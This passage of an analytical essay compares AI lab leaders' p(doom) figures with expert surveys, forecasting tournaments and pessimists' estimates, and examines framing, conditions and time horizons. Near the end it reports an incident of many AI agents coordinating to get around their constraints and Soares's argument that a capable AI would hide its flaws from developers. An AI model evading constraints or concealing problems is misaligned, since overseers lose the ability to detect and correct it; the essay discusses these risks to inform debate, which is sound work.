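The second row should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could end humanity. But the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but randomly assigned groups should hold similar views on average. The gap between the two means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Grace and her colleagues also found medians of 5% and 10% for the same two questions in 2022, with much smaller groups.

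The most likely explanation is that a named cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a more general one that includes it.

The doubling exaggerates the effect, though. People answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the respondents say 10% or more. The share who did was 47% in one group and 51% in the other.

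The 100-year limit made little difference to researchers' answers. The median stayed at 5%, and the fall in the mean was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers may expect nearly all of the risk to come within a century, or many of them may give the same answer with or without a deadline. In either case, we can't infer what they would estimate for a period as short as the ten years Musk once mentioned.

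The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. That mean is little more than half the 16.2% for the first direct question, even though the assumption should raise the risk and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment.

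Respondents who have to divide 100% among outcomes must also think about the good ones, which probably lowered their answers for the bad ones. Amodei divided the future into only two parts, 25% for really bad and 75% for really good. People tend to spread probability over whatever categories they are offered, so with five categories he might have given the worst one less.

Much larger effects are possible. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but framing affects their answers too. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047,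 but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

These results are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer ones in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. Three months later AI Impacts, where she works, published answers to common questions about the survey's methods, but it does not appear to have released results from the 2024 round. The 5% therefore describes opinion seven months after the release of GPT-4. It may still be roughly right, because the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but nobody has shown that opinion has stayed the same despite the advances since then.

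### Extinction and lesser catastrophe, asked separately

The 2023 questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers can't show how much of the risk is extinction alone. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament estimated extinction separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on short-range political and economic questions. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the probability that it would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years.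 They gave each estimate for three deadlines, without having to assume anything about the pace of AI or safety work.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

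These are the medians of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Nearly all the same people answered both questions, so the difference between the answers must come from the outcome asked about. For 2100, the experts' median was four times as high for the deaths of a tenth of humanity as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times as high. A lab leader who meant the broader outcome could give 12% and be no more pessimistic than an expert who gave 3% for extinction.

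The experts' median estimate of extinction risk was also 150 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. In 2022 they saw almost none of the danger as falling in the current decade, but Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger now see a real risk in that period.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. Under this assumption, the median among experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%, and among superforecasters from about 0.2% to 1%. Only about 20 experts took part, and the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause, so some of the increase may reflect other dangers. Still, lab leaders mostly expect AGI well before 2070, so 6% is a fairer comparison for their extinction figures than 3%.

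*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* leads with the tournament experts' median estimates of a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. These estimates cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but are easy to mistake for estimates about AI. Comparing that 20% with Musk's figure would mean comparing the chance that a tenth of humanity dies from any cause with the chance that AI kills everyone.

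Participants also worked in different conditions from someone answering an interviewer on a stage. They argued with teammates over several months, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes. For deadlines after 2030, the institute rewarded them for predicting what other participants would forecast, because some answers could not be scored until 2100. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower risk estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

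### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers answers from May and June 2026. The panel again considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, but in two hypothetical scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

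With slow progress, the median expert gave the catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

An expert's overall estimate for 2100 presumably lies somewhere between the two, but the published figures don't show where. In an earlier result, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that the world was closest to the rapid scenario. That 23% can't simply be multiplied by the 10%, because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of their colleagues to disagree. The institute's report first presented the 23% as a plain probability, but the institute changed the wording after a commenter under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected.

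The two scenarios matter here because most lab leaders expect something close to the rapid one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, if it happens, was around 2050, whereas Demis Hassabis expects AGI around 2030.

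Part of any gap between a leader's percentage and the panel's may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Two people might both put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If one thinks rapid progress is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, their overall estimates are 9.2% and 3.6%. If a leader takes rapid progress for granted, their estimate should be compared with the panel's 10% figure for rapid progress.

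The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which tests AI models, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The May and June survey also shows most clearly how much estimates depend on the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The figure for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1% or 5%, depending on the pace of progress. Phrases like "goes bad" and "really, really badly" set no threshold, so they could refer to an event anywhere on that scale.

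### What 21.5% means in the MIT study

The experts in Scribner's chart used a threshold near the lower end. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm for the period from late 2025 to late 2030.

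The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an AI failure that costly would count as catastrophic in this study even if nobody died. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people.

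On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems acquiring abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design. The category includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents.

That number also assumes "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. When the experts instead assumed pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, the average fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues kept both descriptions short and acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. Even so, changing the assumption lowered the average estimate by nearly half for the same outcome and period.

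The 21.5% is also only one of 24 estimates. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the risks leads to catastrophe, and the 24 estimates can't be added up because the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon would belong both to dangerous capabilities and to the category for weapons and cyberattacks, which the experts put at 21%.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw about a 20% risk of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm "that could kill millions". Mass deaths would meet the definition, but so would financial losses alone, which a reader would not guess from that sentence.

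In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn that their results are difficult to compare with those of forecasting tournaments because their definition of catastrophe is more lenient. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% for 2030, about a sixtieth of Saeri and colleagues' 21.5%. The two estimates also differ in their assumption about safeguards, the experts surveyed and the date, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the groups disagree.

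### The Harvard audience

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for 89 people who answered both before and after.

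They used the first of the 2023 survey's three questions, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band before the event and the 60% to 80% band afterwards. Even the first result is about ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%.

The added instruction makes the question conditional. It rules out most regulation, which should raise the answers, but the survey can't show by how much because everyone in the audience received the same wording. Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect by giving half the audience the original question.

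Several other differences work in the same direction. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. They answered more than two years after the AI researchers did, and AI had advanced a great deal in that time. They also picked from seven bands, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle, while the researchers could type any number. Someone with no firm opinion may choose the middle of a scale. Kestin and Soares name the audience, the instruction, the bands and the dates as likely reasons for the gap.

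The event lasted about an hour, including a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher number afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower number and none gave a higher one. Interviewers have given lab leaders far less to react to, but the leaders have heard the arguments for years, so their answers may be steadier than a newcomer's.

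### One person against a distribution

Anyone comparing a lab leader's figure with a survey must also choose between the survey's median and its mean. The median is the middle answer. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, so a few very high answers can pull it up. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%.

Answers to the first question in the 2023 survey are lopsided in this way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Musk's 10–20% is two to four times the median, but the mean falls inside his range. A journalist could present him as unusually worried by citing the median, or as about average by citing the mean.

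His place in the distribution is more informative than either. Nearly half of those respondents (47%) said 10% or more, and 10% is the lower end of Musk's range. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points and started no higher than the median of 5%, so it ended no higher than 24%. Amodei's 25% would therefore be in the highest quarter if he had been answering this question.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. One person's answer may change from day to day, as Paul Christiano said of his own, but a survey of 1,321 people averages out most of that variation.

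Selection affects both sides of the comparison. Two chief executives who volunteered numbers can't represent all lab leaders, especially when Altman and Hassabis have declined to give one. If the people who decline tend to be less worried, the published figures make lab leaders look more alarmed than they are. Only 15% of the AI researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. Grace and her colleagues kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered participants $50. They looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found none that would change the results much.

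### Which comparisons survive

Some writers avoid these mismatches by assuming what the figures refer to. Growiec and Prettner state in a footnote that individual p(doom) estimates typically refer to human extinction within this century, but Amodei has not said that his 25% refers to either extinction or this century. If it did refer to both, it could be compared directly with the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave, and would be about eight times as high.

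The table marks a mismatch where two estimates differ in outcome, condition or period, or where only one has a limit. Survey results are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Result | Outcome | Condition | Period | Mismatch with Amodei | Mismatch with Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | – | Outcome, perhaps period |
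| Musk, 2024–25 | 10–20% | AI ends or annihilates humanity | None stated | Once "five to ten years", otherwise none | Outcome, perhaps period | – |
| Grace and colleagues, AI advances | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | None | Outcome | Outcome, perhaps period |
| Grace and colleagues, inability to control | 10% | The same, through loss of control only | None | None | Outcome | Outcome, perhaps period |
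| Grace and colleagues, with deadline | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 100 years | Outcome, period | Outcome, period |
| Hadshar, extinction | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Fewer than 5,000 people left | None | By 2100 | Outcome, period | Period |
| Hadshar, catastrophe | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | Over 10% of people die | None | By 2100 | Outcome, period | Outcome, period |
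| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2% or 10% | Over 10% of people die | Slow or rapid AI progress | By 2100 | Outcome, condition, period | Outcome, condition, period |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | No new safeguards | 2025–2030 | Outcome, condition, period | Outcome, condition, period |
| Kestin and Soares, before the event | 40–60% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Companies largely unimpeded | None | Outcome, condition | Outcome, condition, perhaps period |

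No survey matches either man's figure on all three points. Musk's 10–20% can still be compared with the researchers' median of 5%, because correcting the mismatches would leave the gap as it is or widen it. The 5% includes permanent disempowerment, so the researchers' median for extinction alone can only be the same or lower. If Musk's figure covers only ten years, his figure for a longer period must be at least as high.

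Musk therefore gives annihilation a higher probability than the median researcher did in 2023. The nearest exception is the survey question about inability to control AI, whose median answer of 10% equals the bottom of his range, but that 10% also includes disempowerment. His range is also above the tournament AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100. That median is imprecise because there were so few AI experts, and Grace and colleagues give it a confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 10%, which just reaches Musk's lower figure.

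For Amodei the main mismatch is in the other direction, because his 25% covers a broader outcome than the researchers' estimates and would be higher even if he agreed with them completely. If he thought a fifth of his bad futures ended in extinction or permanent disempowerment, he would match their median of 5%. That would be a low share for someone who names loss of control as one of the two main dangers, so he is probably more worried than the median researcher was, but the 25% doesn't prove it.

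If he also counts disasters as small as those in the MIT study, his 25% looks almost low. The experts in that study gave a nearly equal probability to just one kind of risk over only five years, though they had to assume that nobody would add safeguards.

Amodei almost certainly sees more danger than the superforecasters did when they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. To agree with them, he would have to think that only about 1.5% of the futures he counts as bad end in extinction by then. Hardly anyone who worries about losing control of AI would put the share that low. The superforecasters made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

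## Can the figures be compared with those of pessimists?

Lists of p(doom) values put the best-known pessimists at 95% or higher, far above even Amodei's 25%. But the pessimists usually mean the chance of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence, while the lab leaders' figures probably allow for the chance that nobody does. Correcting for this and similar mismatches removes part of the gap. The rest is a real disagreement about whether people can control AI far more capable than they are.

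### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about the chance of a halt

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement. Soares stated the condition more fully in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that building superhuman AI any time soon would be "a death sentence" if people used "anything remotely like modern methods" and understood AI no better than they do now. He also said that nothing in principle prevents humanity from making an AI that does good things. His claim therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence that people build decades from now by methods they understand.

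The title also leaves open how likely anyone is to build it. Soares said that most of his hope comes from "humanity backing off", but he gave no probability for that. He gave no date either, and could tell a story in which less than two years remain or one in which twelve do.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they avoid giving a single number. They would rather see several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Some people give a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it could but won't. If listeners assume that everyone with a high number thinks prevention is impossible, they may give up on preventing an avoidable catastrophe.

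Their overall estimate could still be very high. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but few people have taken it as one. He has since co-written a book urging people to stop developing advanced AI, so he presumably thinks there is some chance they will.

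Other people's versions of his number are unreliable. Geoffrey Hinton said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident, and the book's website corrects him, calling that "an insane degree of confidence". *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book against a blogger's review, denies that the book argues for more than 90% confidence. On this reading, the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and how sure a reader should be of that is a separate question. The distinction is fair, since an engineer can argue that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry without stating a probability. But Soares clearly doesn't think the risk is small. He told Greenberg that people often mishear him as warning of a tiny chance that deserves attention.

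In the same interview, according to the transcript, Soares misreported Amodei's estimate as "a five to 25% chance of killing us all". Amodei's range started at 10% and wasn't limited to extinction. Soares's version makes Amodei sound much closer to the pessimists on extinction than Amodei's own words show.

### What Yampolskiy's nines mean

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, has the highest figures. Business Insider reported 99.9% within the next hundred years, Scribner reported 99.99%, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported 99.999999%. Taken literally, the lowest of these figures gives humanity a 100,000 times greater chance of survival than the highest.

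Yampolskiy doesn't mean his 99% literally. In a podcast interview recorded on 1 September 2026 (The Great Simplification, 2026), he said that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared it to the odds of making a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero without calculating them.

The figure applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on building it, and he would have little reason to campaign for one if he thought a ban had no chance. He gave no odds for a ban, though he expected the labs to build superintelligence "probably next year". He later qualified this, saying that AI might begin improving itself in 2027 and that he didn't know how long the process would take.

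Yampolskiy's hundred-year horizon came from Lex Fridman, who asked him for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation in *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast episode recorded in 2024. When Yampolskiy asked for a timeframe, Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then rephrased the question as the chance of writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs on the first try, and none for a century afterwards. In 2026 he gave no deadline and called the outcome "a question of time".

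A very high figure is much easier to reach over a century. If a superintelligence existed throughout and the risk were the same every year, a yearly risk of only about 6.7% would produce a 99.9% chance of disaster over 100 years. The chance in the first ten years would be about 50%. Yampolskiy doesn't calculate this way, because he thinks control is impossible, but his argument also relies on the claim that a system must work perfectly for as long as it exists.

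He is also estimating a different outcome from the one in the headlines. He told Fridman that superintelligence might kill everyone, make people wish they were dead, or keep them safe but powerless, "like animals in a zoo". If his 99% refers to the impossibility of control, it is the probability of losing control, and extinction is only one possible result.

In 2024 Yampolskiy called Musk's 10–20% estimate "a bit too conservative", according to TechRadar. Both men expect humans to lose control of AI, so they disagree mainly about what happens afterwards. Musk is optimistic, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can predict what a much smarter system will do.

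### Hendrycks's number and Carlsmith's premises

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the Statement on AI Risk. Lists put his p(doom) above 80%. The book's website quotes him as saying in 2023 that it was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The quotation doesn't define doom, give a date by which it would happen or state any conditions, and he doesn't appear to have published a revised figure.

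A rise from 20% to 80% moves the odds of doom from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a factor of 16. If Hendrycks meant the same thing by "doom" both times, he must have seen evidence that he considered at least 16 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that wasn't.

His later work suggests that his 80% may cover more than runaway AI. A strategy paper he co-wrote, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), warns that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could create a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. If he includes that danger, part of his figure concerns what people do with AI, as does part of Amodei's 25%.

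Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined his estimate much more precisely. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability of one kind of catastrophe by 2070. He divided the scenario into six statements and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Statement, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
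|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
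| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both totals are unconditional, because they allow for the chance that nobody builds such systems and for people's attempts to fix them. They also leave out misuse and wars between people, so comparing the 5% with Amodei's 25% doesn't show that Carlsmith was a fifth as worried.

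When the premises of an estimate are written out, a reader can see where a pessimist disagrees. Suppose a pessimist accepts Carlsmith's first two probabilities but puts each of the other four at 95%. The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95⁴, or about 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Both estimates would be for the same outcome by the same date, so the difference would come entirely from beliefs about alignment and about how far the damage would spread.

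### A worked conversion

The lab leaders haven't published premises like these, so any conversion of their figures has to use invented numbers. The ones below are only illustrative.

Suppose a pessimist gives a 95% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence without having solved alignment, and a 60% chance that somebody does so by 2050:

**0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, or 57% by 2050**

This is a minimum, because it counts no danger in the other 40% of cases.

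Now suppose that a lab leader's 25% covers several dangers and that misaligned AI accounts for half of it:

**0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, or 12.5%**

The one-half share is a guess. Grey and Segerie sort the causes of AI risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, such as people becoming too dependent on machines to run their own affairs, but they warn that most real risks will combine several causes, so any split is rough. In Christiano's breakdown, AI takeover made up nearly half of the total. In *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a critic of the book gives 2.6% to misaligned AI and about 8% to other AI dangers, which would make the share about a quarter. A quarter of the leader's 25% would be about 6%.

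| Comparison | Pessimist | Lab leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 95% | 25% | 70 points |
| Misaligned AI only | 95% | 12.5% | 82.5 points |
| Misaligned AI only, allowing for the chance that nobody builds it unsolved by 2050 | 57% | 12.5% | 44.5 points |

In this example, a little over a third of the original gap came from differences between the questions. Limiting the leader's figure to misaligned AI widens the gap, but removing the pessimist's condition narrows it by more.

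Other corrections would widen the gap again. The leader's 12.5% may include disasters from which humanity recovers, and it may also cover years after 2050. Correcting for either would lower the figure.

The two sides may also be closer than their figures suggest. Soares told Greenberg that Hinton's personal estimate is nearer 50%, and that Hinton lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. If lab leaders make the same adjustment and pessimists don't, some of the gap between their figures reflects how much weight each person gives to other people's opinions.

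The remaining 44.5 points don't measure the technical disagreement either, because the pessimist's 57% depends on a political forecast. If the pessimist came to expect a worldwide ban and cut the 60% to 10%, their overall figure would fall to 9.5%, below the leader's 12.5%, even though they still thought superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal.

To leave politics out, both people can assume that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050. If the leader thinks this is 90% likely and that misaligned AI is dangerous only at that level, the 12.5% becomes 0.125 / 0.90, or about 14%. A pessimist who expects nobody to solve alignment in time would say 95%. The gap is then 81 points, wider than between the original figures.

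### Where the two sides really disagree

Amadori and colleagues identify a similar main disagreement. They describe one school of thought that expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, and another that expects humanity to lose control of it and die out or become permanently powerless. The two schools largely agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about whether the builders can keep superintelligence under control.

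Soares argues that alignment is hard because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They know how to run the training process but don't understand what it produces, so they can't find an unwanted aim and delete it. More training may just replace one set of strange drives with another. His example is Musk's attempt to make xAI's chatbot Grok less "woke", after which it called itself "MechaHitler".

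Greenberg objected that developers had clearly gained better control between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Amodei also thinks careful developers can reduce the risk. Neither side can settle the disagreement with current models. The Grok episode shows that retraining can go badly wrong, but not that this is inevitable.

Yampolskiy and Soares both doubt that people could correct a superintelligence's failures after they appear. Yampolskiy says that people can recover from a stolen password but would get only one chance with superintelligence. Soares says that a truly capable system would hide any problem until it was too late to fix. His institute spent years looking for simple mathematical models of an AI that would let people change its aims, but kept finding flaws in the proposals. He infers that the real problem is at least as hard. The flawed proposals are some evidence for that, but they don't show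 that no solution exists.

Fridman countered that AI improves step by step, so dangers should appear on a small scale first, and people can then build defences. Yampolskiy replied that small accidents work like vaccines. After an accident that killed twelve people, he said, the public would notice that everyone else was still alive and carry on.

Both sides can cite an incident from the summer of 2026. By Yampolskiy's account, thousands of OpenAI's agents had worked together for four months to get around their constraints, and he asked what else nobody had noticed yet. But the world survived the failure, OpenAI disclosed it, and calls for a slowdown followed. The incident is evidence against the idea that people always ignore small accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about a system clever enough to avoid discovery altogether.

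Today's models mostly behave helpfully, but this doesn't reassure Soares that present methods will carry over to future ones. He compares today's models to early humans, whose taste for sugar and fat led them to healthy food until they could invent junk food. An observer could not have told whether early humans cared about having descendants or merely had drives that usually produced them. The difference showed only much later, when people invented birth control. Similarly, an AI that cares about people and one with odd aims that happen to suit its training would both look helpful now.

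A reader quoted in the discussion of *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* calls the comparison between evolution and AI training useful for intuition but not decisive, because the two differ in ways that the book mostly doesn't address. Unlike evolution, developers have a goal in mind, and they can choose the training examples, test the result and start again. Another reader replied that the book's online appendices cover some of this. Developers also hope that AI will help them align its successors. Yampolskiy has often heard that answer and thinks it postpones the problem. He did tell Fridman that somebody might find an alternative to neural networks that avoids his objections, though he didn't see how.

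These differences are too large for the dispute to be only about definitions. Even if they agreed on every definition, someone who thinks people will get many chances to correct a misaligned system would disagree with someone who thinks they will get only one. But the gap between 95% and 25% doesn't measure how much they disagree, because it can shrink, grow or reverse when the condition changes.

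The difference in estimates also doesn't explain why one side builds AI and the other wants to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their book's website that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. If only half of the leader's 12.5% were extinction, that would be 6.25%, which is still above 5%. Amodei could agree with the pessimists on the number and still want to build AI because he fears leaving it to others.

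## Are the figures forecasts at all?

Comparing a lab leader's percentage with a survey result or a pessimist's estimate assumes that the leader was forecasting, meaning that they gave an honest best estimate and would revise it if the evidence changed. But a leader may also give a number to show how worried they are, to help their company, or to justify building the technology. These purposes can overlap, since an honest estimate can also be good publicity.

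### Numbers as expressions of worry

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that percentages like his own 10–20% are wild guesses based on "gut feeling", as Scribner reports. In an earlier interview, he gave the same range for the chance that AI will take over, as Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* shows. Axios describes his 10–20% as the chance of extinction. The two probabilities should differ unless he thinks a takeover would kill everyone. Because the range is the same for both outcomes, it looks more like a level of concern than the result of a calculation.

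Hinton explained the concern by comparing humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. That advice is the same whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

Amodei complained about the term p(doom) before answering 25%, which suggests that he would rather have used words. But he has kept to much the same range since 2023, so he didn't invent it on the spot. Yann LeCun thinks any such number is a wild guess, according to Scribner, yet he called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His comparison shows that someone can reject percentages and still make a rough forecast.

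Listeners may not hear the number as the speaker intends it. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside are more likely to hear it as a safety warning.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on these numbers. They say a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and they think nobody can justify a particular probability of AI catastrophe. They don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event, or to companies using such forecasts privately.

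With no past AI catastrophes to count, forecasters have looked for a set of similar past events, called a reference class, and have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that the resulting trend would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

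A forecaster with no reference class might still have a reliable model. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large impacts, and they can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to wreck agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable model. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

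The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions makes someone reliable on AI catastrophe. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

They also argue that a track record can hide large exaggerations of rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 1% risk, exaggerating it ten thousand times. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below this floor, and the penalty for each is small. Luck affects the two forecasters' scores far more. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, the number of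 forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly:

**N ≈ 1/ε⁴**

Here ε is the floor. For a floor of 0.01, N is about 100 million. Under the Brier score, which grades forecasts by their squared error, N is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion for the same floor.

These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the same luck would affect both, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, though hardly anyone makes that many. Fewer forecasts are also needed when the probabilities are as high as the lab leaders'. By the first formula, a forecaster who never went below 10% would stand out after about 10,000. The more serious problem for lab leaders is that even a long record of ordinary predictions wouldn't show skill at predicting an AI catastrophe.

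Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published numbers are too high, because people often go into AI research believing it can change the world, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. The first reason surely applies to people who found AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think people who call for restrictions must carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't show that Amodei's 25% is too high.

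### Why people still use rough numbers

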